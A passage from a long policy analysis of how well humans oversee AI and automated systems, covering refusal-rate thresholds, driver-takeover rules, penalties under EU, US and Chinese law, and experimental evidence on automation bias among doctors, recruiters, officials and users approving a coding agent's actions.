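Chinese standards use percentages more. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued technical requirements for the safety of generative AI services. A provider that checks its model by hand must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A recommended national standard has covered the same topics since November 2025.

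The two refusal rates are similar to h and f. One measures how often the model refuses questions it should refuse, and the other how often it refuses questions it should answer. TC260 therefore saw that a single rate can mislead, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. But these thresholds apply to the model, which is measured against the judgment of the person who marks its answers. The requirements do not set a comparable pair of rates for a recruiter, a doctor or a content reviewer who oversees a model at work.

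The committee could write a test that requires a provider to give its reviewers 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, and that limits how many harmful items they may miss and how many harmless ones they may flag. Such a test would suit content moderation better than hiring, because the regulator itself defines much of what counts as harmful content.

### Seconds at the wheel

Vehicle rules show that lawmakers can set numerical requirements for human oversight. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane without the driver's constant attention. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop the car, except after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The system must also treat the driver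 as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible throughout. The original 2024 version requires a car moving at more than walking pace to prompt the driver to put her hands back on the wheel once they have been off it for more than five seconds. The EU applies both regulations. China is not a party to the agreement behind them, but its industry ministry consulted in September 2025 on a mandatory national standard for driver assistance. The draft also set a limit of about five seconds.

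The United States has no federal vehicle standard that sets a takeover time or a hands-off limit. Its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can require a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent out a software update that added more alerts. Four months later, after further crashes, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. "Defect" is an open standard, much like "effectively", and because no rule set a limit in seconds, the regulator and Tesla had to argue about whether the remedy was adequate.

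Several features of driving make such numbers possible. Every driver faces much the same task, and a sensor can detect whether her hands are on the wheel. Engineers can calculate how far the car travels while she reacts, and if she takes over too late, the result is usually obvious within seconds. Engineers can also test compliance on a track before the car goes on sale, because the rule applies to the car's design rather than to how each buyer behaves.

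Human oversight is hard to measure in hiring, partly because a recruiter may need two minutes for one application and half an hour for another. The employer also learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well those it rejected would have done, so nobody can count all the ranking tool's errors. Lending has the same problem, since a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some errors in both fields can still be checked against facts, such as a repaid debt that the software treats as outstanding, and a test could begin with those.

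The vehicle numbers also measure less than they appear to. The five seconds measure a sign of attention, and the 10 seconds measure the time the system gives the driver. Neither sets the share of dangerous situations that she must notice, and she can hold the wheel and still fail to see a lorry. Hiring rules could set comparable conditions, such as a limit on files per reviewer per day, or a screen that records no decision until the reviewer has opened the application. These would make the ninety-second recruiter easier to catch, although a reviewer who takes longer can still judge applications poorly.

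### What a breach can cost

From December 2027, a provider that breaches Article 14 of the EU AI Act or a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Act's penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, as the European Parliament timeline shows, but companies can't be fined for breaching high-risk duties that have not started. National authorities will also be able to order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market, which may matter more than a fine to a company with one main product.

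Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could be the easier case to bring. An authority might find it hard to prove that a recruiter's oversight was ineffective, but it could compare her employer's statement that she reads every file with logs showing that she opened ten.

The GDPR already allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaches of people's rights, including the right to human intervention. In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for many breaches, including the lack of a proper procedure for riders to obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. The authority could establish this from the company's procedures. It would have needed much more evidence to show that a human reviewer was merely approving the algorithm's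 decisions.

National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Colorado's SB 26-189 creates no new right for individuals to sue. Enforcement therefore rests with the attorney general. If a breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, as it did under the 2024 Act, state consumer law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. Under certain conditions, a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. A company can fix a missing notice by sending it, but a nominal review is harder to fix. A landlord can review a rejected application again properly, but by then someone else may be living in the flat. A company could also wait for a letter from the attorney general before training its reviewers, if it thinks a letter is unlikely and expects to qualify for the 60 days.

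California's penalties are small per violation (roughly $2,700, or $8,000 if intentional), but they can add up. An employer covered by the rules would face about $1 million in penalties if it let its software reject the 390 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened, gave them none of the required notices, and each applicant counted as one unintentional violation.

Such penalties deter only if someone checks compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates, both of which are easy to verify from outside. A December 2025 report by the state comptroller found that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received two complaints about such tools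 in two years. If regulators can overlook a missing online disclosure, they are unlikely to notice a human reviewer who agrees with the software too readily.

China's regulators have the widest range of sanctions. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, they can order a company to correct a breach, confiscate its unlawful income, and suspend or end the service. For serious violations, the fine can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and temporarily bar them from senior posts. The measures on human-like interaction set separate fines of at most 200,000 yuan. That is a minor expense for a large platform, so the threat of suspension is probably a stronger deterrent under those measures.

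The case against the ride-hailing company Didi shows how these powers work together. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan and two executives 1 million yuan each. The app did not return until January 2023. The case concerned the collection and security of personal data, not human review, but it shows that a Chinese regulator can cut off a company's new customers long before it announces a final decision. This makes vague duties such as "necessary measures" riskier to ignore than their wording suggests, though also harder to plan around.

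US federal agencies face no fines under M-25-21. The main sanction is having to stop using a system that doesn't comply, and the chief AI officer who can waive a required practice works for the agency that wants to keep the system. OMB can press the agency to change course. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, can examine how a system works in practice. They could ask for the operators' assessment results, but the memorandum sets no score to compare them with.

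## What experiments show about human overseers

Regulators seldom find out how many of a system's errors an overseer catches. Researchers have measured this since the 1990s, usually by planting wrong outputs and recording how people respond.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security flaws in software, describes two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely too much on a machine. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, hiring software gives a strong applicant a score of 31, and the recruiter rejects her. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, the software overlooks a forged diploma, and so does the recruiter, who would have checked it if working alone. Both mistakes lower the detection rate. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which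 researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. This raises the false override rate.

An early experiment showed how common errors of omission can be. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was nearly always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events.

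Errors of commission are harder to count, because someone who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone. In their 2012 review of automation bias, most of it in healthcare, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which a person changes a correct judgment after seeing a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls this measure more precise because it separates automation bias from other mistakes. Emely Rosbach and colleagues had used it in 2024 with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The reversal rate was 7%, although the AI made the experts more accurate overall.

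### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

The most influential explanation for both kinds of error is limited attention, as Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review. Someone with several tasks looks less often at the one a machine seems to be handling, and can look straight at a wrong reading without taking it in. They found the problem among experts as well as beginners.

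Later work points to the effort of checking as another factor. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people also defer to machines when they have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A hiring tool likewise makes correcting more work than accepting if it lets users accept a ranking with one click but asks for a written reason to change it.

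Trust also grows with experience of a system that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This behaviour is partly reasonable. A recruiter who has checked 200 scores and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is usually a waste of her time, but not whether the next score is right.

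The evidence on whether time pressure causes overseers' errors is mixed. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, it did not make pathologists abandon correct estimates more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

Diffused responsibility is also plausible, since a recruiter may blame a bad rejection partly on the software, its maker or the manager who bought it. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. There is less recent evidence on responsibility than on attention. Unlike the students, an overseer at work has a manager, a workload target and perhaps a legal department.

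### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has the most evidence, because researchers can often establish the right answer. Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

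*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known recent experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between the two figures for each group overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from right ones.

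In a 2026 study by Adnan Taib and colleagues, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. These errors of omission are troubling because the readers had the skill to find many of the cancers. Sánchez cautions that the sample was small and that the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

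Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

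The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed-advice group were sound, so the averages probably understate the effect of a wrong one. If the errors didn't lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap in the flawed cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how these physicians would have done alone.

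*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a larger simulated study with 223 health professionals, compared people with their own baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy to well below the baseline. Such a system can be worth having if it is right often enough, even though its users are poor at catching its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response. Its odds ratio of 46 is extremely imprecise, with a plausible range from 6 to almost 5,900, so it supports the direction of the effect but provides little information about its size.

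None of this proves that people defer to machines in particular. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. This is still a problem for oversight rules, because an overseer who accepts a machine's mistake fails to correct it, even if they would have accepted the same mistake from a colleague.

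### Recruiters and loan officers

The experiment most relevant to the EU AI Act comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would work well or repay. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

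Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two versions at the same low rate. Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

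But the advice still changed which applicants were successful. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their preference for German applicants. The professionals ignored much of the advice that would have earned them money, but accepted enough of the discriminatory advice to reverse the gender gap.

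The warning about discrimination did not make participants any less likely to follow the generic AI. One possible reason is that it was more accurate than the fair version, at about 91% against 85%. A real employer might face the same temptation to choose accuracy over fairness. In interviews after the experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

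The task simplified recruitment. Participants saw only six facts about each applicant, could not read a CV or ask questions, and the job was adding up numbers. These limits probably affect the size of the results more than the basic finding that people with full authority to reject discriminatory advice did not reliably do so. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

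### Approving what an agent does

AI agents pose a different challenge for oversight because they may ask for permission dozens of times in an hour. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

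Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they approve requests without reading them, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read some of what they are shown. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

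Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

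That decline fits the attention explanation well, but it may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who approve requests without reading them get through more. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which would make them less careful than a programmer working on a company's live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it replaced most of these requests with an automated check. But even if programmers were three times as attentive with their own code, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

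Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They were still paying attention, but had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. That may be a better use of limited attention, although the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

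### Do overseers lose their skill?

Overseers who rarely do a task themselves may lose the ability to notice when the machine does it badly. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. In examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI in other examinations. Sánchez reviewed the research and found no other direct evidence of skill loss, but notes that other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the fall.

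*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

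The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, and may have waited for a marker that never appeared. The Norwegians no longer had the AI and may have gone back to their old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could be temporary. The experienced doctors in their study also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

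The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss as large as the Polish one, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. An employer can't learn much about recruiters from either study, since recruiting has no equivalent of spotting a growth on a screen.

### Officials who rarely change the score

Governments' use of risk scores has produced records of how often officials change them. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and the result can influence parole. Staff changed the result in 3.2% of cases, according to figures reported by the Spanish press in 2021. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic abuse will be attacked again. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers, who could raise the automatic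 score but not lower it, kept it unchanged in 95% of cases.

These figures could equally show that the tools are good and seldom need correcting, although many commentators treat them as proof of automation bias. Sánchez adds other innocent explanations for a low override rate in medicine, such as easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. Sánchez also points out that a high rate may come from people who are tired of false alarms.

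Risk scores also make errors hard to define. If a tool puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 10% and he reoffends, the score may still have been right, because one in ten prisoners with that score would be expected to reoffend. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. That figure doesn't show how many of the 55 an attentive officer could have identified among all the women with the same rating. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know what information the officers had and how often they raised a score in cases with similar facts.

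Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often did not follow the recommendations they were given. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk assessment when they decided on bail. In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson found that about 90% of defendants would have been released at the first decision without having to pay if judges had followed the associated recommendations, but only 29% were. Judges adjusted at first and then drifted back towards their old habits, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also notes. They had decided bail for years without a score, and a judge who released a dangerous defendant would get the blame.

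Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the public sector trust algorithms too much. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second experiment found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

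The third experiment tested civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials' attitudes to a score depend partly on recent news, and test results may not hold in later years.

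These findings are strong evidence against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines. They are weaker evidence that oversight works, because the experiments compare two sources of advice instead of measuring how many wrong outputs people catch. People can show automation bias, as the EU AI Act defines it, without trusting a machine more than a colleague.

The best field evidence of officials catching errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate with the help of an algorithm's risk scores. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although they didn't know about the fault. Staff could also read the caller's allegations and the family's records. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated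 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, compared with a 9-point gap under the staff's decisions.

An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for compulsory tests of oversight and cites child-welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In its authors' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with the same algorithm.

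### When a person improves the result

Oversight rules assume that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Many studies omit this comparison, so they can't show whether an overseer is worth having. Most medical trials instead compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't.

Trials of the first kind often have positive results. In Sweden, a trial with 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In China, Wang Pu and colleagues (2019) ran a trial of colonoscopy software with 1,058 patients, and the share in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Patients benefited, and the results show that doctors can make good use of a machine's prompts, but they don't show how many of its errors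 the doctors corrected. These medical trials are also weak evidence about the judges and officials whom China's rules expect to make the final decision, and Chinese courts and ministries appear to have published no override figures like those from Spain.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The combination did relatively better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

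Combinations of people and AI tended to beat both when the people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that overseers who are good at the task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A later review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics quotes, likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

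*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve the reasoning of 50 physicians. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The physicians weren't asked to review the model's answers, so the trial didn't test oversight in the legal sense, but those with GPT-4 still scored 16 points lower than the model alone.

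Cardiologists did better with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model identified most of these, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Many of the invented details were easy to check against the file, such as a feature that the heart scan report did not mention.

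Many of these results suggest that overseers do well when checking an output takes much less effort than doing the whole task, or when they have information the machine lacks. For example, a doctor can look at the marked spot on a screen, and the staff in Allegheny could read the allegations. But a physician who receives a complete and well-written diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning to find a flaw. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for the medical studies, but calls it a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly. By this standard, a recruiter who sees only a score and a rank is poorly placed to oversee the software. Comparing the score with the application would help, but it requires much of the work that the software was meant to save.

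Trained staff could do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Real patients and a real chance of being blamed should make people more careful than a simulation does, and experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, though the most experienced still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the experiments contain far more errors than a working system would. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and Qazi's altered recommendations were wrong in half. A participant who notices one bad answer has reason to look for others. A recruiter whose tool misjudges 1% of 400 applications has to find four errors among 396 correct results, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that she would be more likely to miss each one than if errors were common.

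## Which safeguards against automation bias work

A safeguard against automation bias can make overseers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or only more suspicious of all outputs. Suspicion raises both the detection rate and the false override rate. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied this distinction to AI oversight in 2024, borrowing it from signal detection theory, which analyses how people distinguish signals from noise. A recruiter who reverses twice as many scores after a training course may be no better at spotting the wrong ones. Many tests of safeguards report only whether people checked more, or only what they did when the machine was wrong, so they don't show whether false overrides also rose.

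### Awareness and warnings

The AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it (Article 14(4)(b), European Commission text). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias and left out others, such as algorithm aversion.

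Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 puts the duty to address automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but psychologists also trace automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which depend largely on the deployer. A software company can't know that a recruiter reads applications at the end of a ten-hour shift. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty, because the "necessary" competence and training in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. This reading is sensible, though an employer could reply that Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

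Laux and Ruschemeier would judge a provider by results, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. Enforcement is harder still, because an authority would then have to show that automation bias had occurred. One bad decision can't show this, as a recruiter might have made the same mistake without the AI, and repeating her work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions she worked under, such as what she knew about the bias and how quickly she made each decision.

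Disagreement about fairness also makes automation bias harder to detect. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the recruiter's software proposes interviewing four of the men and three of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. The recruiter may still consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she leaves the list unchanged, an outsider can't easily tell whether she deferred to the software or judged the list fair herself.

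The duty could also make providers overcorrect. A company that fears a fine for automation bias might have its product express doubt about every score, which would lead recruiters to override too many scores. Those mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. Providers could then no longer rely on a sentence in the manual once research had shown that such sentences don't work.

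Some warnings help. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received general information, another learned that the system could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The group warned about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, and participants who checked more thoroughly tended to choose more suitable applicants. The reminder of responsibility did not increase checking. The paper also describes an older flight-simulation study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. This directly supports Article 14(4)(b).

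Other warnings have failed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not change what recruiters and bankers did either. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, found that people stop noticing standard disclaimers, and that some people trusted the system more because they took a disclaimer as a sign of its honesty.

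A permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes is therefore a poor way to comply. A note that the tool underrates foreign degrees might work better, because the recruiter would know which applications to check.

### Training on failures

The evidence is stronger for practice with a failing system than for general instruction. In several process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, participants who had seen the automation go wrong during training relied on it less afterwards. These results do not show whether participants also relied on it less when it was right.

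*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that flawed AI advice misled physicians even though they had all taken a course on AI. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *What is Human in Judgment?* found US military cadets less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and treats this as initial evidence that training helps. However, cadets also differ from the public in age and education, and the academy selected them, so training may not explain the difference.

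Professional experience is no substitute for training on the tool. Johannes Walter, an economist interviewed by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, gives the example of judges. They have extensive judicial training, but there is little research on what would improve their use of AI advice.

Neither Article 26 nor M-25-21 requires training to include examples of AI errors. An employer could add them cheaply by giving a new recruiter fifty old applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and then showing her which errors she missed.

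### Explanations

Article 14 and M-25-21 assume that people oversee a system better if they can interpret its output. The experiments support this only under certain conditions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one case the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

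Whether explanations reduce over-reliance seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose the ranking tool marks an applicant down for having no forklift licence and highlights the relevant part of the form. The recruiter can check that in seconds. If the tool instead reports "limited leadership potential", she has to read the whole application to check, and may well accept the phrase without doing so.

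The format of a model's output also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which a language model that set out its reasoning step by step improved radiologists' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% over working without a model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, increased the risk of following wrong suggestions. The step-by-step reasoning presumably gave the radiologists something to compare with the image.

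*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, reports a randomised study in which explanations did not fully offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Providers that add explanations to their products should therefore test them with wrong outputs as well as right ones.

### Accountability for the result

Students in Skitka's study made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, but reminding participants of their responsibility had no effect in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. This is perhaps because people respond to the prospect of someone examining their decisions, and not to being told they are responsible.

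People may also be less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts worked on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentives explains much of the bias in earlier research. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly.

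Accountability can also weaken oversight if it applies only to disagreement. Green notes that Allegheny County's child-welfare agency has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides of an algorithm's score. Such a rule deters careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score the easier choice. Similar extra work discouraged corrections in the data-labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An employer that wants reasons from its recruiter should also ask for them when she accepts a score, at least in a sample of cases.

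### A second reviewer

A short formula shows how much the stadium gains from the second guard that the AI Act requires. If each guard misses a share *m* of false matches, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share that gets past both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

In the earlier example, where each guard misses 60%, both miss 36% if their misses are unrelated (*r* = 0), 48% if the correlation is 0.5, and 60% if their misses are identical (*r* = 1). Requiring both guards to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each guard wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, independent guards will together reject almost 10%.

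Two guards checking the same face recognition match are likely to make the same mistakes, because they see the same two photographs and both know that the software found a match. Green cites a trial of live face recognition in London in which police officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In the flight simulations that Kupfer and colleagues review, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

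Breast screening is the field with the most experience of using second readers. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers but doubles the work. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if AI does the first reading. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with marks made by either the AI or another radiologist. For a random half of the cases, they knew which of the two had made the marks.

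The second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, and dismissed 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. When they knew who had read first, the share of cases in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Labeling results that come from software may therefore be worthwhile. However, the final decisions were correct less often after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers removed.

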